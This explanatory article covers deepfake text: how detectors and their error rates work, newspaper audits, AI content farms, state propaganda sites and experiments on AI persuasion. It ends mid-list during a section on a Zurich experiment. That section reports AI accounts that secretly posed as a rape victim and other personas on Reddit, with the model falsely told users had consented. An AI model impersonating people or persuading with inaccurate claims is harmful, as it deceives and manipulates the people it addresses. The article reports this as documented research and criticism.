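# Deepfake text in news and social media: detection, authenticity checks and the risk of misuse

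## What deepfake text is and how detectors are scored

Deepfake text is writing that a language model has produced, wholly or largely, and that someone presents as a person's work. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue any text it receives; ChatGPT runs on one. Typical examples of deepfake text are an article on a fabricated news site under an invented reporter's byline and a comment from a social media account that software runs under a human name. Machine-written text is a wider category that covers everything a language model generates, including many summaries, translations and form letters that deceive nobody. A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written.

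The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning" and "fake", and most people know it from doctored video. Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2020), in *TweepFake*, applied it to writing as well. They collected 25,572 tweets, half from people and half from 23 bots that imitated them. Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Text Detection*, and Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake Text Detection in the Wild*, used "deepfake text" for any convincing output of a language model, whether or not it misled anyone. The newer version of Li's paper, *MAGE* (2023), replaces the term in its title with "machine-generated text". The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower definition. *Article 3* limits "deep fake" to image, audio and video content, which excludes fabricated articles, though the Act may place other requirements on their publishers.

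Concern about such text predates today's chatbots. On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation and faked social media posts among the dangers. The Star's *The AI that can write a fake news story* (2019) described a sample in which the model extended two sentences about nuclear material stolen from a train in Cincinnati into a seven-paragraph news story with invented quotations from officials. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academics in the field as largely negative, with some complaining that the model was nothing special. OpenAI released the full model that November, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported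 "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

### Machine-written, misattributed or false

Someone who asks whether a text is fake may want to know whether a machine wrote it, whether the named author or outlet really published it, or whether it is true. The answers come apart easily:

| Text | Did a machine write it? | Did the named source publish it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate weather report that a forecaster generates and posts on its own site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
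| A rumour that a person invents and posts under their own name | No | Yes | No |
| A reporter's correct story, copied onto a site that imitates a different newspaper | No | No | Yes |
| The GPT-2 story about stolen nuclear material, if someone posted it under a newspaper's name | Yes | No | No |

Automated news is not new, and much of it is harmless. BusinessLIVE's *AI is getting good at fake news* (2019) pointed out that algorithms had long turned press releases and financial data into basic news stories by stringing formulaic passages together.

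A detector assesses only whether a machine wrote a text. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether a detector could also tell true text from false. They had a language model add statements to CNN news stories and sorted the additions by hand into true and false. They then trained a version of Grover, an early detector, to distinguish stories with false additions from those with true ones, and it was right 71% of the time. In another test, they changed New York Times articles only by inserting or deleting words such as "not". The detector's accuracy was 53%, hardly better than chance, when an article had two such changes, and 65% when it had ten.

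Yet the same type of detector could pick out a single machine-written sentence in a human-written article with high accuracy. Schuster and colleagues argue that people's style shifts when they lie, whereas a model's style stays the same whether its statements are true or false. They still considered stylistic analysis useful against impersonation. But it is a poor test of truth. A detector would be correct to flag an accurate machine-written weather report, but the flag would not help the reader, and a false rumour written by a person should pass.

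### How a language model produces text

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sebastian Raschka (2026) illustrates this with the phrase "The capital of Germany is". The program splits the phrase into tokens and replaces each with a number. The model uses these numbers to score each possible next token, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, in this case nearly always "Berlin". The program appends the token and repeats the procedure on the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

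In mathematical terms, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it:

P(text) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Text can often continue in several reasonable ways. Google DeepMind gives the example "My favorite tropical fruits are", which could be followed by mango, lychee, papaya or durian. Suppose the model gives mango a probability of 0.5, papaya 0.25, lychee 0.15 and durian 0.1. The simplest rule is always to take the most likely token, but Pu and colleagues note that this tends to produce repetitive text. Most systems therefore remove the less likely tokens and draw at random from the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. With k = 2, only mango and papaya remain, and their probabilities are rescaled to about 0.67 and 0.33 so that they add up to 1. Top-p sampling keeps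 the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total. With p = 0.9, it removes only durian. Another setting, temperature, makes the distribution sharper or flatter before the draw. Low temperatures give safer and less varied wording.

Both detection and watermarking depend on this procedure. Because the draws favour high-probability tokens, machine-written text tends to contain more high-probability words than human writing does, and one family of detectors measures this. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the model's operator adds during generation, for instance by slightly adjusting the probabilities before each draw, so that a matching test can find it later. Without a watermark, text pasted into a web page is a string of ordinary words with no record of the probabilities used to generate it.

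### Mixed text

A news article can be partly human-written and partly machine-written. A reporter may draft it and have a model tighten it, or a model may draft it and the reporter rewrite half. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) separates these two cases, on the ground that a text's creator and its editor leave different marks, and sorts texts into four classes instead of two. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) found no consistent definition of what detectors are supposed to detect. One definition they quote covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a reporter's own article after a model had corrected the grammar.

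Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, offer a way to draw an explicit line between human and AI text. They start from a record of how a text was produced, its "genesis", which labels every token as human, AI or mixed in origin (such as a human word that a model corrected). They then set a cut-off, τ (tau), between 0 and 1, and count a passage as AI text if its share of AI tokens is at least τ. If a model supplied 120 of an essay's 400 tokens, the AI share is 30%, so the essay is AI text if τ is 0.1 and human text if τ is 0.5. Either cut-off is defensible. The word "largely" in the definition of deepfake text needs a similar cut-off before anyone can test whether a text meets it.

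To study real co-writing, Dycke and colleagues had 99 people write in an editor that logged every change and every model suggestion. They kept 362 texts, about three-quarters of them co-written. On average, a model supplied 51% of the tokens, and the text switched between human and AI passages about 23 times. Older test collections often have only a few long human and AI blocks per text, or use an unstated cut-off for labelling a text as AI. In two of them, every document in the portions examined was labelled as AI text, although some contained no AI tokens, according to Dycke and colleagues' reconstruction.

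The choice of rule changes how good a detector appears to be. Dycke and colleagues tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on the logged texts. When a document was labelled AI text if a model had written at least half its tokens, the two wrongly flagged 11.5% and 15.5% of the documents labelled human. When each sentence was labelled separately, and sentences a model had only polished were not counted as AI text, they wrongly flagged 54% and 60% of the sentences labelled human. These flags count as wrong because they contradict the rule, but many of these documents and sentences did contain a model's words. Human editing, by contrast, can make machine-written text harder to detect, according to a test on about 6,500 expert-edited texts cited in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026). In the same test, text that a model had edited still did not pass as human.

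Dycke and colleagues consider a rule for whole documents suitable for propaganda and bot networks. That seems right where an operator posts a model's output with little or no editing. The rule is a bad fit for a newsroom that lets its reporters use a model to correct grammar.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Once a rule defines which texts count as machine-written, we can count a detector's mistakes. Most detectors return a score, and the user picks a threshold above which the detector flags a text. (This threshold is separate from τ, which is part of the definition.) The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors are split. Geng and Poibeau observe that an accuracy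 of 85% means 15% errors, which may be missed machine-written texts or wrongly flagged human-written ones.

Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold, but it can mislead people who want to use a detector, since they have to choose one.

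A detector can rank texts well and still misclassify many of them because its threshold is wrong. Li and colleagues collected 447,674 texts, including machine-written ones from 27 models, and tested a trained detector on kinds of writing that were absent from its training. Its AUC was 0.93, but at the threshold in use it recognised 98.75% of the machine-written texts and only 38.05% of the human ones, a false positive rate of about 62%. When they used a small sample of the new kind of writing (0.1% of the data) to choose another threshold, the average of the two recognition rates rose from 68% to about 82%. A detector that performs well in the laboratory may therefore need a new threshold for every setting, and choosing one requires labelled examples from that setting.

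### Why rare targets produce false alarms

Suppose a platform chooses a detector's threshold well and runs the detector over 1,000,000 posts. The detector catches 90% of machine-written posts and has a false positive rate of 1%. How far the platform can trust a flag still depends on the base rate, the share of checked posts that are machine-written.

| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
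| Machine-written posts | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Human-written posts | 950,000 | 995,000 |
| Correct flags (90% of machine-written posts) | 45,000 | 4,500 |
| Wrong flags (1% of human-written posts) | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 17% | 69% |

Nothing about the detector differs between the two columns. When machine-written posts are rare, 1% of the very large number of human posts outweighs 90% of the small number of machine-written ones. With b for the base rate, the general formula is:

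share of flags that are wrong = FPR × (1 − b) ÷ [FPR × (1 − b) + TPR × b]

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. The formula also shows where improvement pays. At a base rate of 0.5%, a detector that caught every machine-written post would still be wrong in 67% of its flags. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, with the catch rate still at 90%, would bring the figure down to 18%.

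OpenAI came to a similar view while releasing GPT-2 in stages. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August 2019, it wrote that to work, a detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, with very few false positives. The methods available then reached the low to mid-90s. The detector OpenAI published that November caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for use without human judgment and other information about a post.

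Such information can help by raising the base rate. If investigators first narrow their search to a group of suspicious accounts, and half of the posts from those accounts are machine-written, only about 1% of the flags from the detector in the table would be wrong.

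## Who publishes machine-written news and posts, and how much there is

The share of text that is machine-written varies widely between kinds of publisher, as do the reasons for using a language model. Newspapers mostly want to save labour, for example by having a model draft the weather report. AI content farms are websites that publish machine-written articles in bulk without disclosing it, and they look like the work of journalists. Their aim is to make money from advertising. State-linked operations run similar sites to spread propaganda. On social media, the publishers range from people who have a chatbot word their posts to bots that post under invented names.

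### Newspapers

The most detailed evidence on newspapers comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, an audit by Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025). They started with a list of 6,175 American newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 that were reachable and had an active feed of new articles. About twice a week between 15 June and 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each paper, 186,507 in all. They ran every article through Pangram, a commercial detector that labels a text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

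Pangram flagged 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, for a total of 9.1%. The 5.2% figure is closer to the share of deepfake text, because Russell and colleagues could not tell how much of a mixed article a model had written.

Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The circulation figures are mostly from 2019 and cover only about half the newspapers. The gap narrows if every newspaper counts equally, however many articles it publishes, with averages of 5.0% for the large newspapers and 8.5% for the small ones. Russell and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter editorial rules at national newspapers and limited resources at local ones.

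The differences between subjects fit the labour-saving explanation. Pangram flagged weather articles most often, at 27.7%, followed by science and technology at 16.1%, but only 4.3% of articles on conflict and war. Rates also varied by owner. Pangram flagged 20.9% of articles at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and 13.4% at those owned by Advance Publications, but under 2% at four other groups. At Advance, it flagged 74.4% of weather articles. One of the company's sites, Oregon Live, tells readers that generative AI drafted its forecast from National Weather Service information and that staff reviewed it.

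Pangram detected machine-written text in 31.0% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, compared with 8.0% of English articles. Some of the flagged non-English articles could be machine translations of human-written ones, although a small check by Russell and colleagues suggested that Pangram still classifies such translations as human.

Few newspapers are as open about using AI as Oregon Live. Russell and colleagues read 100 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only five disclosed the use of AI, all of them about weather or air quality. They found no public AI policy at 91 of the 100 newspapers. Every article in the sample was labeled "AI-generated", so light AI editing cannot explain the missing disclosures. If Pangram's labels are right and the sample is typical, about 5% of the articles in the whole audit were machine-written without disclosure,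 which makes them deepfake text.

Articles flagged as AI-generated aren't necessarily fabricated. Among those with at least one quotation longer than 50 words, 76.1% had a long quotation that Pangram classified as human-written, which suggests that many are based on real statements. But the risk of error does seem higher. The conference version of the audit, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026), added a fact check, in which AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain "hallucinated" claims, meaning details that a model had made up.

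### Opinion pages

At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, machine-written text turned up mainly in opinion pieces. Russell and colleagues compared opinion and news articles that the three papers published between June and September 2025:

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% |
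| New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% |

Opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to be flagged. Most writers with flagged pieces were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Russell and colleagues found rates below 0.5% among the veteran columnists they examined. Guests write outside the newsroom, so editors may not know that they used a model. Pangram labelled 86.5% of the flagged opinion pieces as mixed, and quite possibly many of the writers had only asked a model to edit their work.

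Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on 44,803 opinion pieces that the three papers published between August 2022 and September 2025. It flagged just under 1% of them over the whole period, but the yearly share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

### Correcting for detector errors

All these percentages are shares of flagged articles, so they depend on how often the detector errs. Several of the audit's authors work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, and one, Max Spero, is its chief executive. The audit uses the company's own figure for Pangram's false positive rate on news, 0.001%, but also cites outside studies that found low rates. Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with its competitor GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles. GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels and 78.4% of its "AI-generated" labels.

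If we know a detector's true and false positive rates, we can correct for its errors. With b again for the base rate:

flagged share = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)

Solving for b, the true share of machine-written texts, gives:

true share = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Suppose Pangram catches 95% of machine-written articles and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, a thousand times the company's figure. The audit's 9.1% then becomes (0.091 − 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.086, or 8.6%. The correction is small because false positives explain only a small part of the flags. It is much larger, relative to the estimate, where the flagged share is low. This table keeps the true positive rate at 95% and varies the false positive rate:

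| Articles | Flagged | True share if FPR is 0.001% | If FPR is 0.1% | If FPR is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Papers with circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Opinion pieces at three national papers, summer 2025 | 4.56% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Opinion pieces at the same papers, 2022–2025 | 0.96% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0% |

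If the false positive rate is 1%, the formula gives a result slightly below zero for the full set of opinion pieces. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 448 of 44,803 human-written pieces. Pangram flagged only about 430, so false positives could account for all of them.

False positives are unlikely to explain the rise in flagged opinion pieces from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4%. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of opinion writing in these papers, it should have flagged about 1% of the 2022 pieces. False positives could explain the rise only if human columnists have since begun to write more like chatbots.

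Russell and colleagues similarly checked ten reporters who had several flagged articles in the audit and had been publishing since before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pangram flagged almost none of their older articles but 40.4% of those from 2025. The ten are among the heaviest users of AI, so they are a poor guide to reporters in general. But because Pangram flagged so few of their older articles, it is probably not just reacting to their personal style.

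The test by Dycke and colleagues showed that Pangram's false positive rate depends on the rule for labelling mixed text. A reader of the audit therefore has to decide whether mixed articles count before choosing a rate for the formula.

### Content farms

One paper in the audit, the Argonaut, turned out to consist entirely of machine-written articles by invented reporters. Sites like this are the concern of NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sources. It classifies a website as an AI content farm if it meets three criteria:

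- AI produces a substantial portion of the site's content, according to Pangram.
- The site does not clearly disclose this.
- An average reader would assume that human writers or journalists produced the content.

NewsGuard's analysts review the results and remove false positives. The company's public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, also requires strong evidence that a site publishes without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in its articles. A site could qualify even if all its articles were accurate, but many qualifying sites do publish falsehoods. In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of the rapper Bad Bunny for the halftime show. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. The story carried advertisements from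 Expedia, AT&T and other large brands.

NewsGuard counted 1,121 sites as of 11 November 2024, according to O'Connor's *Watch Out* (2024). By March 2026 its count was 3,006, and the company said 300 to 500 new sites were appearing each month. Jordaan's *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, published in July 2026, gives a newer total of 3,749 but no date for the count. At the March rate, the total would have reached at least 4,200 by July, so either the figure was already some months old or growth had slowed.

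The advertising measurement firm DoubleVerify found that the operators of a network of more than 200 AI slop websites spent less than $2.25 to generate each article page, as Axios reported in *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). Automated systems place advertisements on such sites, often without the advertiser choosing the site. According to DoubleVerify data in Flynn and Fischer's *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (2026), monthly requests for advertisements on pages of low-quality AI content rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. The number of sites with such content was more than five times as high in the second quarter as a year earlier, and their traffic had quadrupled. DoubleVerify and NewsGuard both sell tools for avoiding these sites, which gives them a commercial interest in the problem but also access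 to data that few academics have.

### The French count

A separate French count is much higher. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the news site Next, began a list of AI-generated news sites in early 2024 and had found about 75 by May. By July 2026, Jordaan reports, he had found more than 15,000 in French and about 1,500 in English. Manach doesn't use detectors because he thinks they make too many errors. Instead, he checks whether the named journalists exist, how many articles they publish in a day, who appears in the legal notice, and which other sites have the same owner or advertising account.

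NewsGuard's total for 16 languages is about a quarter of Manach's for French, probably because they count different things. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, a December 2025 presentation by Krug and Manach, describes the 8,900 sites then on the list as "wholly or partly" AI-generated, which is looser than NewsGuard's "substantial portion". Manach says that fewer than 300 publishers launched over three-quarters of the sites on the list, and that about 100 of these publishers run networks of more than 20 sites each. One reason to own so many is to link to other websites and push those up the search rankings, which Press Gazette calls "backlinking" in *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*. The other source of income is advertising on articles that Google Discover, a feed of recommended stories on phones, shows to large numbers of people. Manach told Jordaan that two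 publishers had made over $2 million in three months from a single English-language site on Discover.

The number of sites is a poor guide to how much people read them. *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a joint release by the French publishers' association GESTE, Next and the audience measurement firm Médiamétrie, gives audience figures for 232 of the sites, all of which Google Discover or Microsoft's MSN portal had recommended. In April 2026 they drew 23 million visitors, nearly 40% of the French population, up from 15.7 million in October 2025. Part of the rise may come from the choice of sites, since the earlier measurement covered only those recommended by Discover.

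Krug and Manach found that in October 2025, visitors to the AI-generated sites opened 4.4 million pages a day and spent 25 seconds on each, compared with 171 million pages and 68 seconds for news sites in general. A quarter of the population saw at least one AI-generated site in a month, but the sites' page views were under 3% of those of the news category. People aged 65 and over made up 43% of their daily visitors, compared with 35% for news sites. The AI-generated sites depend on a few companies for most of their traffic. Over three-quarters of visits came through Google, a share that had fallen to just over 60% by the following April, with Meta's platforms supplying 17%.

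### Bought titles and invented reporters

Content farms often have generic names, such as Times Business News, but a real publication with an established readership is a more effective disguise. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), an investigation for the technology site Futurism, describes how the company Brown Brothers Media bought established online publications and filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count. In 2025, the company claimed that its sites received more than 50 million page views a month, which outsiders cannot easily check.

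The articles appeared under the names of journalists and experts who did not exist. According to Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, the supposed author at Space Daily, one of the acquired titles, was a NASA engineer the company had made up. Space Daily and two other acquired titles, VegOut and Silicon Canals, often held the top places in the personalised section of Google News. By 30 September 2026, about two weeks after the investigation appeared, the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, according to Harrison Dupré and Christian's follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*.

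Space Daily really did publish these articles, so checking only that would not have revealed that their author was fake. Readers who trusted Space Daily because of its earlier reporting had no obvious sign that its ownership and methods had changed.

Invented reporters appear at other outlets too. The South Florida Standard, which called itself an independent, locally owned publication, had an entirely fictitious staff, with AI-generated portraits and biographies to match their subjects. Harrison Dupré, in *Sloperation Down*, credits the discovery to The Florida Trib and a KCRW podcast. Global News' *AI 'journalists' start to appear in Canada* (2026) includes the case of Geneviève Tremblay, a "Quebec correspondent" who was covering several stories a day in the autumn of 2026. Manach told Jordaan that half the journalists on some sites of one large French media group did not exist. An implausible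 number of articles is among the easier signs to check, and Manach has seen 500 in a day under a single byline.

### State-linked sites

In March 2026, NewsGuard's list contained 3,006 content farms. The company had linked 358 of them, or 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose websites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. These sites don't need to earn money, because their purpose is to give other accounts and outlets an apparently independent source to cite for a false story. The full state-linked share is higher than 12%, since NewsGuard also tracks sites tied to China and Iran. Manach says most of the sites he has found exist to make money.

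Commercial and political publishers can supply each other with material. A content farm called CitizenWatchReport published a false claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and large social media accounts in the United States then spread it. NewsGuard's account does not establish that anyone in Russia commissioned the article, and even without a commission, a site that publishes dozens of unchecked stories a day will eventually produce one that suits a propagandist.

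### Social media

Estimates for social media are scarcer and vary widely by platform. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, collected about 2.4 million posts from Medium (essays and articles), Quora (questions and answers) and Reddit (discussions). They trained a detector partly on posts they had generated with 12 language models, then used it to track the share of posts flagged as machine-written from January 2022 to October 2024.

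The first month of this series is useful for correcting the last. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, few people were posting machine-written text, so nearly all the flags from that month are presumably false positives. The last column of this table treats the January 2022 share as the detector's false positive rate on each platform and again assumes that it catches 95% of machine-written posts:

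| Platform | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged, October 2024 | Corrected share, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% | 38% |
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% | 40% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% | 1.2% |

The correction barely changes the estimates for Medium and Quora, but it halves the one for Reddit, where about half the posts that the detector flagged in October 2024 were probably written by people. Deleting every flagged post would therefore have worked fairly well on Quora but badly on Reddit.

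Medium and Quora may have much higher shares because they mostly publish fairly long explanatory writing, which chatbots produce easily. The figures do not identify who posted the text. A flagged answer on Quora might come from a person who wanted help with their English, a marketer or a bot, and only some of these would be trying to mislead readers about anything beyond their writing style. The data also end in October 2024, so they probably understate current use on platforms where the share was still rising.

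Very short posts are even harder to measure. Russell and colleagues limited their test of quotations to those longer than 50 words because Pangram is less reliable on shorter text, and many social media posts and comments are shorter than that. The percentages for Medium and Quora therefore cannot be applied to a platform made up mostly of one-line replies, where detectors have the least text from which to identify a social bot.

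## Whether machine-written propaganda persuades and spreads

We cannot tell from a count of machine-written articles whether anyone reads or believes them. Language models could worsen disinformation by making it cheaper to produce, writing it more persuasively than people do, tailoring it to each reader, or giving one operator many false accounts that appear to agree with one another. Researchers have measured the first three, but the case for the fourth still rests mostly on argument.

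### Cheaper production

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare before-and-after record of a real influence operation, meaning a coordinated and concealed effort to sway public opinion. It examines DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September, they began using a language model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from that day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, which makes the switch easy to date.

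Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier part of the earlier period as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time as the switch.

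The subjects changed too. A statistical model divided each article among 28 topics, and Wack and colleagues calculated the entropy of the division:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is topic i's share of the article. An article on a single topic has an entropy of 0. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Strictly, this means that individual articles mixed more topics, which is not quite the same as the site covering more of them. The change of sources is better evidence of breadth. Once a model could add the slant they wanted, the operators no longer depended on a few outlets that already had it.

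The machine-rewritten articles seem to have served mainly to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper. The site's successes were separate, carefully crafted false stories, such as one claiming that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. Wack and colleagues measured how much machine-written text the operators published, not how many people read it.

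Lower costs also allow new suppliers to enter the market. An investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, told Axios that many more companies could now offer influence operations as a service (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

### Propaganda articles

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) is the standard experiment on persuasion, but it is now quite old. It surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, using six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing and three GPT-3 articles on each of the same topics. Respondents rated their agreement with each original article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border.

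| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Any GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts that a fluent English speaker had edited | 46.4% |
| Edited prompts, best of three articles on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unfiltered articles were slightly less persuasive than the originals. With either kind of human help, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The 52.7% for the "best" articles is probably inflated by luck, because they were the ones that had won the most agreement in the survey itself. A propagandist without survey data could not choose as well. The large effects in every row may also be partly due to the topics, since few Americans probably had firm views on who was paying for the wall. Respondents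 also answered immediately after reading.

Wack and colleagues ran a similar test with 880 American adults and 20 DC Weekly articles about the war in Ukraine, half copied before the switch and half written by the model after it. Both sets raised readers' agreement. The copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible with either set. The model's articles were therefore about as persuasive as human-written ones from The Gateway Pundit and RT.

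Later work on written messages also suggests that models and people are about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible standardised difference of 0.02 between the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which models matched human experts at writing static text. Propagandists could benefit from using models that are only as persuasive as people if machine-written articles cost much less.

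### Conversations

Models are more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising. In August 2025, conversations with four current models raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a human advocate. But the chatbots had more time to make their case, since the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the typical conversation included 614 words from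 the chatbot. An earlier study with an older model had found no such gap. None of the four models refused to argue its assigned position.

A fairer contest pits models against people in the same chat window. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this with persuaders who stood to win up to £1,000. The debaters among them had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance. The table gives the average shift in agreement, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political:

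| Persuader | Shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Whether the claims were true mattered little, because participants were largely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up. The 2025 experiments had also found that the techniques that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

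An operator who wants a chatbot to pass as a person cannot let it send 300 words within a second. Participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human-like, but the limits that made it more plausible as a person also removed its lead over experts. It was still about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and far more persuasive than anyone most influence operations can hire.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

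### Tailoring to individuals

Tailoring messages to each reader, which is often the focus of fears about AI propaganda, added little persuasive effect in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They gave models information about participants' existing opinions and, in some versions, their age, gender and politics. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points. Tailoring may still help an operator decide whom to contact, which these experiments did not test.

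### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Survey participants are paid and know they are in a study. To avoid both problems, researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on people who did not know they were being studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

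The team randomly assigned each post to one of three types of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalised ones also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. The third type came from a model trained on past comments that had won deltas, which users award to comments that change their view. The abstract of *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) gives success rates of 17% for generic replies, 18% for personalised ones and 9% for the third type, against 3% for human commenters.

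The researchers did not ask the users or moderators for permission, and the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team followed neither part of it. In one prompt, the team falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The principal investigator received a formal warning,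 Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

Ethics aside, the headline comparison with human commenters is hard to use:

- The researchers dropped posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If people who changed their minds were more or less likely to delete their posts, the rates are biased.
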